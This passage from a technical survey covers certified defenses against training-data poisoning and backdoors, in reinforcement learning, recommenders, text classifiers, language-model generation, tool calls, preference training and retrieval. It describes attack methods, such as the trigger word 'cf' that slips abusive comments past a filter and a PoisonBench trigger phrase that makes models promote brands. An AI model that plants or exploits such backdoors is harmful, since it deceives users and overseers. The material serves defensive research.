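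*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) adapts DPA to reinforcement learning. It splits the trajectories into up to 100 partitions, trains a policy on each, and has the policies vote on every action. The poison budget counts whole trajectories added or removed, so replacing one counts as two changes, however many of its steps the attacker alters. For a single state, DPA's formula gives the certified radius.

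Some states are much more vulnerable than others. In the game Pong, a wrong move matters most when the ball reaches the paddle, and the policies may disagree at that moment. Wu and colleagues therefore also tried adding up the votes from the last few states. In one example, six policies split three to three between two actions in the latest state, and the first action wins the tie, so the radius is zero. Over the last seven states, the first action leads by 36 votes to 6. Corrupting a policy that always chose the first action can switch its seven votes to the second, which cuts the lead of 30 by 14. Corrupting two such policies leaves a lead of 2, and corrupting a third reverses it, so the radius is 2.

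This works only if good actions stay the same from one moment to the next. The table gives results for 50 policies trained with DQN, a standard method that learns to predict the future reward of each action. Freeway (crossing a road) and Breakout (ball and paddle) are Atari games, and Highway is a driving simulation.

| Game | Reward, one policy trained on all data | Reward, vote on latest state | Mean radius (trajectories) | Reward, vote on last four states | Mean radius (trajectories) |
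|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 11.7 | 17.2 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 2.1 | 15.0 | 1.9 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 7.2 | 13.4 | 6.3 |

In Freeway, the agent mostly keeps walking forward, so older votes help slightly. In the other two games, it has to change its action often, and older votes ruin its play. Even the best radii are a tiny fraction of the dataset, which had 121,892 trajectories for Freeway and 209,049 for Breakout.

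### Searching every run an attacker could cause

A large radius in one state doesn't limit the total reward, because an attack may prevent the agent from ever reaching that state. Wu and colleagues bound the reward by simulating all the runs that an attacker could bring about. At each state, they first find the actions that $K$ corrupted policies could force. If $n_a$ policies vote for action $a$, the attacker can force $a$ when

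$$\sum_{a' \neq a} \max\{n_{a'} - n_a - K + \mathbb{1}[a' < a],\ 0\} \le K.$$

The attacker gives all $K$ corrupted votes to action $a$ and must take enough of them from rival actions to put $a$ ahead. If 30 policies vote "forward", 12 vote "stay" and 8 vote "back", and ties go to the action listed first, the attacker must corrupt 10 policies to force "stay" and 12 to force "back".

The search starts from the run without poison. It then raises $K$ to the next value at which some state allows a new action, follows each new branch to the end of the game, and records the lowest total reward. With $K = 10$ in the example, the search must follow both "forward" and "stay" from that state. The set of possible actions is exact for one state, but the search recomputes the set at every state. The bound therefore allows for an attacker who corrupts different policies at different moments of the same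 run, which no real attack can do. It is sound but can be too low.

The method needs a deterministic game, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. The number of branches in the search grows exponentially with the length of the run. Wu and colleagues therefore stopped Freeway after 400 steps and Breakout after 75, so the Atari results cover little more than the opening of each game. Only Highway, with 30 steps, ran to its end. Without poison, the policies earned 4 points in the shortened Freeway, 2 in the shortened Breakout and 28.31 in Highway, and the certified reward can only fall from there. The search also assumes an unaltered game, so it doesn't cover a trigger in the images that the agent sees.

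### Private training for offline data

In *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) replaced the partitions with differentially private training. The budget counts either whole trajectories or single transitions, the steps within a trajectory. Training limits the influence of each trajectory or transition and adds noise, much as DP-SGD does for single examples.

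Their reward bound needs no tree search. If the reward $X$ lies between 0 and $b$, its expected value is

$$J = \int_0^b \Pr[X > t]\, dt.$$

Differential privacy limits how far poisoning can move each of these probabilities. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ describe the combined effect of all $r$ changes, adding up the limits gives

$$J_{\text{poisoned}} \ge e^{-\varepsilon}\,(J_{\text{clean}} - b\delta).$$

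For example, with $J_{\text{clean}} = 80$, $b = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the expected reward after the attack is at least 48. The argument also covers games with chance events and continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint. The bound applies to the average over all policies the noisy training might produce, so a particular trained policy can do worse.

To estimate $J_{\text{clean}}$, Liu and colleagues trained 50 policies and let each play ten games. They treated the 500 games as independent, which gives a margin of error of 8.7% of the maximum reward. But games by the same policy share one training run, and with only 50 independent results the same formula would give a margin of 28%.

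Liu and colleagues report much larger certificates than COPA. At similar rewards, the mean radius for an action was 58.7 trajectories against 10.1 in Freeway, and 7.6 against 6.6 in Breakout. They also report keeping at least half the reward in Freeway with 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, against 0.008% for COPA. Most of that gap comes from dataset size. Liu and colleagues used 976 trajectories and COPA used 121,892, so these percentages amount to about 70 and 10 trajectories. COPA's 10 is also lower than the 17 that an average Freeway action withstood in COPA's own tests, because an attacker can reduce the total reward by targeting only a few vulnerable steps.

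Results on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, show the gap between the reward bound and the damage done by known attacks. With moderate noise and no poison, the policies averaged 87.0.

| Poisoned trajectories (of 2,000) | Certified expected reward | Reward after randomizing the recorded rewards | Reward after reversing their signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 48.8 | 79.7 | 68.5 |
| 400 | 23.2 | 75.9 | 61.0 |

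The trajectory certificates look too large, however. With the strongest noise ($\sigma = 3$), the mean action radius in Freeway was 102 trajectories. If each training step drew 32 of the 976 trajectories, as the stated batch size suggests, the Gaussian estimate from the section on randomization gives a radius of at most about 17 after one pass over the data, even if all 50 policies agree. More passes lower it. The reported radii exceed what differential privacy can prove, unless training was extremely short or each step drew far fewer trajectories. The same doubt applies to the HalfCheetah bounds. The radii for single transitions, up to a mean of 160 out of 2 million, don't conflict with this limit unless training made more than about 20 passes.

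The same five researchers wrote the 2023 certificate in which Saxena and colleagues later found an error. The new work takes its basic inequality from that certificate, but describes the step from one changed example to many as group privacy, which is a valid method.

### An attacker who watches the model learn

Some models keep training as new feedback arrives, and an attacker can look at the current model before choosing the next poisoned example. DPA's proof covers such an attacker if the clean examples don't depend on the model, because it holds for every training set within the budget. But if a fixed share of an endless stream is poisoned, the number of poisoned examples eventually exceeds any fixed radius.

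Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, bound the long-run average damage instead. At each step, the example comes from the attacker with a fixed probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise from the clean data. The attacker knows the current parameters $\theta$ and may pick any example $z$ from an allowed set. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the damage at parameters $\theta$, and $\theta'$ the parameters after the next update. Then for any function $\lambda$, the long-run average damage is at most

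$$\max_{\theta,\, z}\ \Big( \ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] - \lambda(\theta) \Big).$$

This holds because $\lambda$ is bounded, so its changes average out to zero over a long run. Adding the expected change at each step therefore doesn't alter the average damage, which can't exceed the largest value of the bracket. Any bounded $\lambda$ gives a valid bound, though a poor choice gives a loose one, so the defender can search for the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest bound.

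Suppose a program keeps a running estimate $\theta$ of an average and moves it a tenth of the way toward each new number. The clean numbers have mean 0 and variance 1. The attacker supplies 5% of the numbers, each between −3 and 3, and the damage is the squared error $\theta^2$. With $\lambda(\theta) = 6.6\,\theta^2$, the largest value of the bracket is 0.124, so no strategy can raise the average squared error above 0.124. The average squared error is 0.053 without an attacker and 0.095 with an attacker who always submits 3.

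Bose and colleagues derived the bound for estimating averages and for linear classifiers. Their experiments used two-class tasks from MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with 1% to 5% of the stream poisoned. They also tested a linear model that predicts how helpful people will find a chatbot's answer, a small version of the preference training in the next section. In the image tests, the damage from every attack they tried stayed below the certified bound.

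The defender also needs to know the clean data distribution to compute the bound. Bose and colleagues avoided this requirement by using related tasks, such as telling fours from nines, to choose the learning rate and the penalty on large parameters, and then running the learner on ones and sevens. The framework could in principle cover a backdoor if the damage were defined as the error on inputs with a trigger, but the defender would have to choose that trigger in advance. In the image experiments, the attacker only tried to raise the error on ordinary data.

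### Recommendations that survive fake users

A recommender system learns from a table of ratings, with one row per user. An attacker can open fake accounts and rate items to change what other people see. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes a limit on the number of fake users, but each one can rate any number of items in any way. It trains many base recommenders, each on a random subset of users, much as bagging trains on random subsets of examples. Each base recommender suggests a few items to every user in its subset, and each user's final list contains the items suggested to them most often.

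Suppose there are 1,000 genuine users and each subset has 100. Of the base recommenders whose subsets include a certain user, 95% suggest film A, 80% suggest B and 60% suggest C, so these three films form that user's list. The next most common suggestions are D (30%), E (20%) and F (10%).

With two fake users, about 81% of the subsets that include this user contain no fake users. In the worst case, the base recommenders built from the other 19% all drop C and suggest D. C then keeps at least $0.81 \times 60\% \approx 49\%$, while D gets at most $0.81 \times 30\% + 19\% \approx 43\%$, so the list keeps all its films. With three fake users, D could overtake C, but at most one film can drop out, because B keeps at least 58% and E, which would have to overtake it, gets at most 41%.

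| Fake users | Subsets without a fake user | Films certain to stay on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 3 |
| 2 | 81% | 3 |
| 3 | 73% | 2 |
| 4 | 66% | 2 |
| 5 | 59% | 1 |
| 6 | 54% | 0 |

These figures assume the percentages are known exactly. Sampling error shrinks the certificate, as it does for bagging. Jia and colleagues also use the fact that a base recommender has only a few slots, so it can't promote many new items at once.

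Smaller subsets would include fewer fake users, but a base recommender makes suggestions only to the users in its subset. In the example, only one in ten subsets includes this user, and smaller subsets would reduce that share.

Jia and colleagues tested PORE on three sets of film ratings from MovieLens. The smallest has 943 users and 1,682 films, the next has 6,040 users and 3,952 films, and the third has about 10 million ratings. They held back a quarter of each user's ratings and counted how many of those films were certain to appear on the user's recommendation list despite an attack. Certified precision is this number divided by the length of the list. PORE did substantially better than a direct adaptation of bagging in which each base recommender suggests one item. Without an attack, it was about as good as an ordinary recommender trained on all the ratings.

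A seller who pays for fake accounts usually wants to get one product onto many users' recommendation lists. A certificate that nine of the ten items on a list will stay there doesn't rule this out, because the product needs only the tenth place. The proof also assumes that the original data contains no fake accounts and covers only the addition of users, so a platform that already has fake accounts would need a proof that covers deleting users instead.

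## Certificates for language models

Language models are neural networks that predict how a text continues, and they can write almost any text. Developers first train them on enormous amounts of text (pre-training) and then on a much smaller set of examples of the behavior they want (fine-tuning). Nearly all the certificates below cover only the fine-tuning data. Certificates are easiest to get when the model only sorts texts into a few classes, because each answer is then a label and votes can be counted as they are for images.

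### Trigger words

In a text classifier, the trigger can be a single word. An attacker might add the meaningless word "cf" to some training comments, label them "normal", and later add it to an abusive comment to get it past a filter. DPA could in principle certify such a classifier, but the attack poisons too many examples. HSOL, a dataset for spotting toxic language, has 5,823 training comments. Poisoning 1% of them changes 58 comments, so DPA needs at least 116 partitions, with only about 50 comments in each, to have any chance of a certificate.

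Pei, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *TextGuard*, divide the words among the base models instead of the comments:

1. Hash every word into one of $m$ groups, so that a given word always lands in the same group.
2. Split each training text into $m$ short texts, one per group. Sort the words in each by a fixed numbering, and give each short text the label of the whole.
3. Train one classifier on each group's short texts.
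4. Split the test text in the same way and let the classifiers vote.

The word "cf" can reach only one classifier, both in training and in the test text, no matter how many texts contain it. A trigger of $t$ words can therefore corrupt at most $t$ votes. DPA's formula gives the radius, now measured in trigger words instead of training examples. If seven classifiers vote six to one, the prediction withstands any trigger of up to two words. Sorting the words removes their order, so the proof also covers triggers that rearrange a sentence.

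This is a joint certificate, like the one from splitting images into groups of pixels. The table gives certified accuracy against one trigger word when the attacker poisons 1% of the training texts and relabels them.

| Dataset | Classes | DPA | Bagging | TextGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 2 | 0% | 0% | 39.0% |
| HSOL (toxic language) | 2 | 12.4% | 5.2% | 62.3% |
| AG's News (topics) | 4 | 0% | 0% | 75.9% |

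With 10% of the texts poisoned, DPA and bagging certified nothing, while TextGuard's figures fell by at most three points.

Certification lowers accuracy when there is no trigger. Comments in HSOL average 14 words, so with seven groups each classifier sees about two words, out of order. With 10% of the labels wrong and no trigger, the vote was right on 76.1% of comments, compared with 96.9% for one ordinary classifier. A single trigger word cut the ordinary classifier's accuracy to 0.08%, while TextGuard certified 56.2%. At three trigger words, the most that seven groups can handle, it certified 12.3%. The 39% on SST-2 is below the 50% expected from random guessing on a two-class task.

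TextGuard's proof doesn't cover wrong labels on the poisoned texts, because every classifier learns from every label. Pei and colleagues accounted for this by relabeling a random share of the training texts before computing the certificates. On HSOL, raising that share from 10% to 30% lowered certified accuracy for one-word triggers from 56.2% to 22.5%. An attacker who chooses which texts to relabel could do more damage than random relabeling. If every poisoned text is correctly labeled, the certificate holds however many there are.

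For practical use, Pei and colleagues offer a version that keeps the word order and gives each classifier the whole test text, though the proof does not cover this version. It resisted inserted words and sentences well, but an attack that paraphrases texts into a fixed sentence structure succeeded 44% of the time on HSOL with 10% of the data poisoned.

Randomized smoothing is harder to apply to text. RAB's Gaussian noise can be added only to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, and Pei and colleagues point out that this gives no guarantee against an inserted word. He and others (2025) randomize the text itself. Ghitu and Wicker describe this method as combining randomized smoothing with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a few promising options out of very many, to certify against backdoors.

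### A few labeled examples per class

A user who trusts a large pre-trained model may need only a few labeled examples to build a classifier. The model turns each text or picture into features, and a new input gets the label of the class whose examples have the closest features. The usual method averages the features in each class, so one extreme example can move the average anywhere.

*FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) replaces the average distance with a trimmed average. For each class, it measures the distance from the test input to each of its labeled examples, discards the $K'$ largest and $K'$ smallest, and averages the rest. It predicts the class with the smallest trimmed average.

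Suppose a user sorts forum posts by topic, with five examples per topic, and FCert discards the two largest and two smallest distances for each topic, which leaves the middle one. A new post is at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from the posts about space and 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 from those about hockey, so FCert labels it "space" because 3 is less than 8. If an attacker replaces two examples in every topic, the worst case is that the two nearest space posts become very distant and the two farthest hockey posts become very close. The middle distances are then 5 and 6, and the label is still "space". With three replacements per topic, the attacker controls the middle distance and no certificate is possible.

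FCert can therefore certify against poisoning of at most just under half of each class, here two of every five examples. This is a far larger share than in any experiment with general poisoning of a large training set. The radius is also tight, because Wang and colleagues construct an attack that poisons one more example and changes the prediction or produces a tie.

The FCert paper tests the method on images and on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 18,000 forum posts on 20 topics. The text features came from Google's PaLM-2 and from OpenAI. FCert had higher certified accuracy than DPA, bagging and nearest neighbors in every test. On images, its certified accuracy was even higher than the accuracy of undefended methods under one particular attack. The default tests used only 20 batches of five test inputs each.

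FCert requires the user to trust the pre-trained model, and its certificate doesn't cover a trigger in the test input. Wang and colleagues suggest combining FCert with proofs against changed test inputs but leave this to future work.

### Why generated text is harder

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the prompt and everything it has written so far. Ghitu and Wicker explain why DPA's certificate doesn't apply directly to language models.

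Each token's vote depends on the tokens before it, so DPA can certify the tenth token only if the first nine stay the same. If poisoning changes the third token, the base models continue from different text, and the certificates for the later tokens no longer apply.

The number of possible outputs is also enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. If each base model writes a whole answer and that answer counts as its vote, the votes will rarely agree.

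Finally, most changes to a model's output are harmless. If a refusal starts with "Unfortunately" instead of "Sorry", an ordinary certificate counts the change as a successful attack, even though the user gets the same answer in different words.

Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two properties. An answer is stable at a given budget if no poisoning within that budget can change any of its tokens. It is valid if no poisoning within the budget can make the model produce a harmful output the defender named in advance. Stability matters for a dose in a set of instructions, where any change could be dangerous, while validity suits a refusal.

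### Moving votes toward a forbidden word

Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA) trains its models exactly as DPA does but counts the votes differently. For each forbidden token, it finds the smallest number of votes an attacker must move to make that token win.

Suppose 20 base models vote on the first word of a reply. "Sorry" gets 8 votes, "I" gets 7, "Unfortunately" gets 4, and the forbidden word "Sure" gets 1. The attacker's best strategy is to repeatedly move a vote to "Sure" from whichever other word has the most.

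| Votes moved | "Sorry" | "I" | "Unfortunately" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

An attacker must move five votes to make "Sure" win. Each changed training example moves at most one vote, so the validity radius is 4. The stability radius is 0, because moving a single vote from "Sorry" to "I" changes the first word.

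Four moves are enough to bring "Sure" level with "Sorry", but "I" is then ahead of both, so the attacker needs a fifth move. Considering only the gap between "Sorry" and "Sure" would therefore give a smaller radius.

Ghitu and Wicker present TPA as the first algorithm for certifying against targeted attacks. Its counting method is new only in being applied to generated text, since COPA's test for whether corrupted policies can force an action gives the same answer.

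A longer answer can be certified by having the base models vote on each token in turn. The ensemble adds the winner to the text, and all the models continue from there. If the budget is within the radius of the first token, that token can't change, so the second vote starts from the same text, and the same argument applies to each later token. The smallest radius among the first $L$ tokens therefore holds for all of them.

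At each position in a forbidden sentence, the defender gives the models the preceding tokens and computes how many changes would force the sentence's next token. Ghitu and Wicker again take the smallest radius. This is more cautious than necessary for one exact sentence, because the attacker must win the vote at every position, so the largest radius is also a valid bound.

Validity has a weakness that mirrors the problem with stability, because its guarantee covers only the wording the defender listed. If the defender forbids "Sure", a poisoned model may still start with "Of course", and a harmful instruction phrased differently needs its own certificate.

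### Phrases and several prompts

When the base models vote on every token, each must wait for all the others to vote before it can continue. Ghitu and Wicker also tried letting each model write several tokens alone and treating the whole phrase as one label, so that the same certificates apply to phrases. This is ordinary token voting if each phrase is one token long. The models rarely agree on every word of a long phrase, so the vote margins shrink as phrases get longer.

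In tests with five-token phrases, the later phrases of an answer often had larger certificates than the earlier ones. Ghitu and Wicker found that the models tended to produce the same standard refusal in the same words. Large certificates of this kind partly reflect answers with little content, and the effect gets stronger as each model trains on less data.

They also adapt collective certificates to cover several prompts. If a user follows up with "Are you sure?", the attacker has to control both answers with the same corrupted parts of the data. In their theorem, they describe the solver's maximum as the share of prompts that keep their answers, but the program maximizes the share that change.

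### Tool calls

Language models increasingly act by calling outside programs, or tools, for example to send a payment. To certify such calls, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 parts of 100. On each part they fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them.

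| Version | Accuracy in choosing the tool | Median radius |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 40% | not applicable |
| Fine-tuning only the last three layers | 54% | 163 |
| Fine-tuning all layers | 67% | 249 |

A radius of 249 is essentially the maximum for 500 votes, so in at least half of the test cases nearly all 500 models made the same prediction. If the attacker inserts examples, this radius is 0.5% of the training data. An edited example counts as two changes, so the guarantee covers only about 124 edits, or 0.25%.

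The experiment treats every other valid tool call as forbidden. Ruling them all out proves that the call can't change to another valid one, so the result is closer to a stability certificate for a choice among 150 tools than to a test of validity in free text. That helps explain why the radii are so large. About a third of the calls went to the wrong tool, and an ensemble that agrees on a wrong tool also gets a large radius. The baseline is a model without fine-tuning, not one fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much splitting the data reduced accuracy.

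### Preference training

Developers also fine-tune models on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to give the preferred one. Ghitu and Wicker split a public set of such comparisons from Anthropic into 20 parts and used it to train three small models with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method. The table shows the share of test prompts for which the first token of the answer provably stays the same, under plain vote counting and under a run-off between the top two tokens.

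| Model | Plain, 5 changes | Run-off, 5 changes | Plain, 9 changes | Run-off, 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 70.2% | 96.3% | 45.5% | 62.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 45.2% | 90.6% | 9.6% | 42.4% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 67.4% | 94.8% | 22.5% | 53.9% |

Nine changes is the most that 20 votes can certify, and plain voting reaches it only if all 20 models agree.

These figures are for one token. With the run-off, the certificate covered the first eight tokens on average if the attacker changed one example, and about one token if the attacker changed nine. The paper's abstract highlights the eight-token result.

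For validity, the forbidden text was the helpful but potentially unsafe answer in each comparison. With nine changes, TPA proved that the attacker could not force the first token of that text for 26% to 55% of prompts, depending on the model. On average, the proofs ruled out the forbidden text for 20 to 25 tokens at one change and for eight or nine tokens at nine changes.

Collective certificates over batches of 100 prompts raised the certified share of prompts for the first token at nine changes to between 92.6% and 99.0%. These gains look too large to be right. For Gemma, the single-prompt results imply that seven well-chosen corrupted parts can force the forbidden token on 34% of prompts. Judging by the vote counts that fit these results, nine parts picked at random would force it on roughly four-fifths of those prompts. A single attack should therefore succeed on more than a quarter of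 all prompts, but the collective certificate caps this at 4.5%. The stability results, where collective certificates added at most nine points, don't show this problem.

Ghitu and Wicker conclude that ordinary fine-tuning on examples is much more secure than preference training, but their experiments don't isolate the effect of the training method. The tool-calling test had 500 parts and a choice among 150 tools, while the preference test had 20 parts and free text.

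### A backdoor in a tenth of the data

Ghitu and Wicker also attacked their preference-trained models, using a method from PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark by Fu and others. They altered 10% of the comparisons so that the preferred answers mentioned a particular subject, such as Tesla or Starbucks, whenever the prompt ended with "What do you think?". They then measured how much more often each poisoned model mentioned the subject after the trigger than a clean model did.

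| Model | Increase, one model trained on all the data | Increase, vote of 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 9% to 49% | 0% to 6% |
| Gemma2-2B | 1% to 13% | 0.3% to 2% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 9% to 41% | 0.2% to 4% |

The ranges cover four subjects and two settings for how randomly the models choose their words. The vote did better in every case, though Gemma hardly learned the backdoor.

No certificate applies here, because an attack on a tenth of the data puts poison in all 20 parts. The usual explanation for why voting works, that most base models never see the poison, doesn't apply either, because each base model trains on roughly the same share of poisoned data as the single model. The base models trained for only 250 steps each, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so they may have learned the backdoor less well. Testing a single model trained for 250 steps on one part would show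 how much of the protection comes from the vote.

### What the defender has to trust

Every base model in these experiments starts from the same pre-trained model, so a backdoor planted during pre-training could affect all of them and produce a unanimous wrong vote. TextGuard has the same gap because all its classifiers start from BERT, a public pre-trained language model. Wang and colleagues argue that known targeted attacks on pre-training change the features of only a few chosen inputs, which would leave average accuracy nearly intact. That does not help a defender who cares about those inputs. Extending vote counting to pre-training would require pre-training every base model separately on its own share of the text. Unlike the other defenses, the smoothing method of He and others is aimed at backdoors from pre-training.

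Ghitu and Wicker don't treat adding a trigger to the prompt as a separate attacker capability, so their certificates have the same gap as DPA's. A large radius for a prompt that ends with "What do you think?" is still useful, since a clean model would not normally mention Tesla after such an ordinary phrase. It doesn't protect against a prompt that would also manipulate a clean model.

As in DPA, training and voting must be deterministic. The models in the preference experiments generate text partly at random, so the defender must fix the random seeds.

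*Certifying Robustness to Adaptive Data Poisoning* (Bose et al., 2024) proposed an early version of the previous section's bounds for use against attackers who adapt while a model keeps learning from human feedback. The paper illustrated this version only on estimating an average.

### Documents the model reads

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents for each question and gives the model the passages it finds. An attacker can plant a false passage in the collection without changing the training data, so none of the certificates above apply.

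Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) apply partitioning to retrieved passages in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. Their defense, RobustRAG, divides the passages into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers. Ghitu and Wicker describe two ways of combining them. In the first, the defender collects the keywords that appear in many of the answers and asks the model to write a final answer from those. In the second, the defender adds up the next-token probabilities that the model produces from each group and uses the leading token only if it is far enough ahead.

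Suppose the search returns ten passages, each in its own group, and the defender keeps words that appear in at least three of the ten answers. One malicious passage can corrupt only one answer, so it can't by itself make the defender keep a word that appears in none of the other answers. It also can't remove a word that appears in five answers, because the word will still appear in at least four.

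For some questions, Xiang and colleagues can certify a minimum quality for the response as long as the model reads no more than a set number of malicious passages for that question, whatever those passages contain. The researchers tested this on three datasets and three language models, with short answers and longer texts. A model with a backdoor from its training data would bring that backdoor to every group of passages, so the vote among the groups would not remove it.

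## Theorems on how much poisoning any defense can withstand

DPA's median radius on CIFAR-10 was nine insertions or deletions, but a better method might reach 90 or 900. Some theorems limit every method by proving that an attack of a certain size defeats any learner.

### The lethal dose conjecture

In 2022, Wang and colleagues proposed a limit they call the lethal dose conjecture. They conjecture that if even the best learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify a certain input correctly, no defense trained on $N$ examples can withstand more than about $N/n$ poisons. For example, if recognizing a particular truck takes 500 images, a defense trained on 50,000 images could withstand at most on the order of 100 poisons.

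In symbols, let $x_0$ be the input, $y_0$ its most probable label, $D_n$ a random clean training set of $n$ examples and $f_D(x_0)$ the learner's answer after training on $D$. Let $n$ be the smallest size at which some learner reaches

$$\Pr[f_{D_n}(x_0) = y_0] \ge \tau$$

for a fixed $\tau$, such as 90%. The conjecture is that for every $N$ and every learner there is an attack $T$ with

$$\Pr[f_{T(D_N)}(x_0) = y_0] \le \frac{1}{|Y|} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\,|T(D_N) - D_N| \le C\,\frac{N}{n}.$$

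Here $|Y|$ is the number of labels, so the attack leaves the learner no better than random guessing. The second expression is the average number of insertions and deletions, and $C$ is a constant that must be the same for all tasks.

The attacker knows how the clean data is distributed. Wang and colleagues consider only learners that respond sensibly to the data, and they define "sensibly" separately for each task. Without this restriction, a program that always answers "truck" would withstand any attack meant to make it misclassify a truck.

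### Two sources of data that look alike

The argument for the conjecture compares two possible worlds, $U$ and $V$, that produce slightly different data and in which $x_0$ has different correct labels. Their total variation distance $\delta$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. We can draw examples in pairs, one from each world, so that the two examples in a pair differ with probability $\delta$.

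- **Learning is slow.** With $n$ clean examples, all the pairs match with probability at least $1 - n\delta$. The learner then sees the same data in both worlds and gives the same answer. To make its answers differ between the worlds with probability $\tau$, it needs at least $\tau/\delta$ examples.
- **Poisoning is cheap.** In world $U$, the attacker replaces each example with its partner from $V$. This changes only $\delta N$ examples on average, and the result is exactly what world $V$ would have produced. Every learner then answers as it would in $V$.

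If $\delta$ is 0.001 and $\tau$ is 0.5, a learner needs at least 500 clean examples, and an attacker replaces about 50 examples in a training set of 50,000.

### Matching ten pictures to ten labels

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for a task with $k$ inputs and $k$ labels in an unknown one-to-one matching. Each training example shows a random input with its correct label. This resembles classifying photographs with perfect features, which already group the trucks together and the birds together, so only the groups' names are missing. The learner must treat labels alike, so if someone swaps "truck" and "bird" throughout the training data, its probabilities for those two answers must swap too.

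A learner that has seen a labeled truck knows the answer for trucks. If it has seen neither a truck nor a bird, it can't prefer one label to the other, so it is right at most half the time. Its accuracy after $n$ examples is therefore at most

$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^n\left(1 - \frac{1}{k-1}\right)^n.$$

With ten labels, 90% accuracy takes at least eight examples. Simple memorizing gets there with 22. In general, $n$ grows in proportion to $k$.

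Suppose the attacker wants trucks misclassified. There is at least one wrong label, say "bird", that the learner gives trucks with probability at most $1/k$. If the attacker swaps the labels "truck" and "bird" throughout the training set, the learner will call trucks "truck" only as often as it used to call them "bird". The swap relabels $2N/k$ examples on average, which is 10,000 out of 50,000 when there are ten classes. So as $k$ grows, the learner needs more data and the attacker needs less poison, at the rate the conjecture requires.

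The conjecture also holds for pure memorization, in which each of $m$ inputs has its own unrelated label. The learner must see an input to learn its label, which takes about $m$ examples. The attacker can prevent this by deleting every copy of that input, about $N/m$ examples.

### Noisy labels

Wang and colleagues also present Gaussian classes with unknown centers as a proved case. Let $\Delta$ be the total variation distance between two such classes whose centers lie $d_2 - d_1$ apart, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the distances from the input to its nearest and second-nearest centers. They proved that a learner needs at least about $k/\Delta$ examples and that an attacker needs to change at most about $\Delta N/k$ training examples. These two results match only if $k/\Delta$ examples are also enough to learn, which is not the case when $\Delta$ is small, because locating a center to within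 $\Delta$ takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ examples.

A biased coin shows that the problem isn't limited to this proof. Suppose there is only one input, and its label is "heads" 51% of the time and "tails" otherwise. A learner that takes the more common label needs about 4,100 examples to find the right answer 90% of the time. With a million examples, $N/n$ is about 240. But heads then outnumber tails by about 20,000, so an attacker has to flip about 10,000 labels, roughly 40 times $N/n$. For a coin with 50.1% heads and the same $N/n$, the ratio is about 400. The ratio grows without limit as the coin gets fairer, so no constant $C$ works for all coins.

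The conjecture therefore can't hold as stated for inputs with noisy labels. It looks most plausible for tasks like the matching, in which a single clean example of the right kind determines the answer. Wang and colleagues left the general case unproved. For photographs, a developer can't calculate the limit, because $n$ is the number of examples the best possible learner needs, and training a known learner gives only an upper bound on $n$.

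### Defenses that need less data

If the conjecture holds for a task, DPA is optimal up to a constant factor. Suppose each partition has $n$ examples, so there are $N/n$ base models, and the correct label leads the runner-up by a fixed share $a$ of the votes. The certified radius is then about

$$\frac{a}{2}\cdot\frac{N}{n},$$

which is also proportional to $N/n$. The same holds for Finite Aggregation, the version of DPA with overlapping training sets. Under the conjecture, then, a developer who wants a much better defense should look for a learner that needs less data.

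Wang and colleagues tested this strategy using stronger image distortions and longer training. These changes roughly doubled DPA's certified budget on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on GTSRB, at similar accuracy. The gains are consistent with the reduction in data that the base models needed, but DPA's own formula predicts this relationship without the conjecture. The experiment supports the strategy but doesn't test whether another defense could do far better.

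The nearest-neighbor certificates of Jia, Liu and colleagues looked like such a defense because, on CIFAR-10, they withstood many more poisons than DPA at settings with low accuracy on clean images. However, their classifier compared images by a fixed summary of edge directions, while DPA's networks learned from the pixels. Wang and colleagues gave DPA the same summary and had each base model take the majority label among the images in its partition that were close enough to the test image, or abstain if there were none. DPA's certified accuracy was then similar to that of nearest neighbors. The advantage had come from a learner that needed less data, as the conjecture predicts. This explains one apparent counterexample on one dataset, and there may be others.

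### An attack with about √N poisons

Other theorems describe attackers who choose one test input in advance and poison the data so that the trained model gets it wrong. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) studied an attacker who sees the whole training set and replaces some examples with others that are also correctly labeled. They proved that, for any deterministic learner trained on $N$ examples, about $\sqrt{N}$ replacements, up to logarithmic factors, can raise the chance of an error on the chosen input to nearly 100%. The learner must have some chance of that error without poisoning, but it can be as small as $1/N$ or $1/N^2$.

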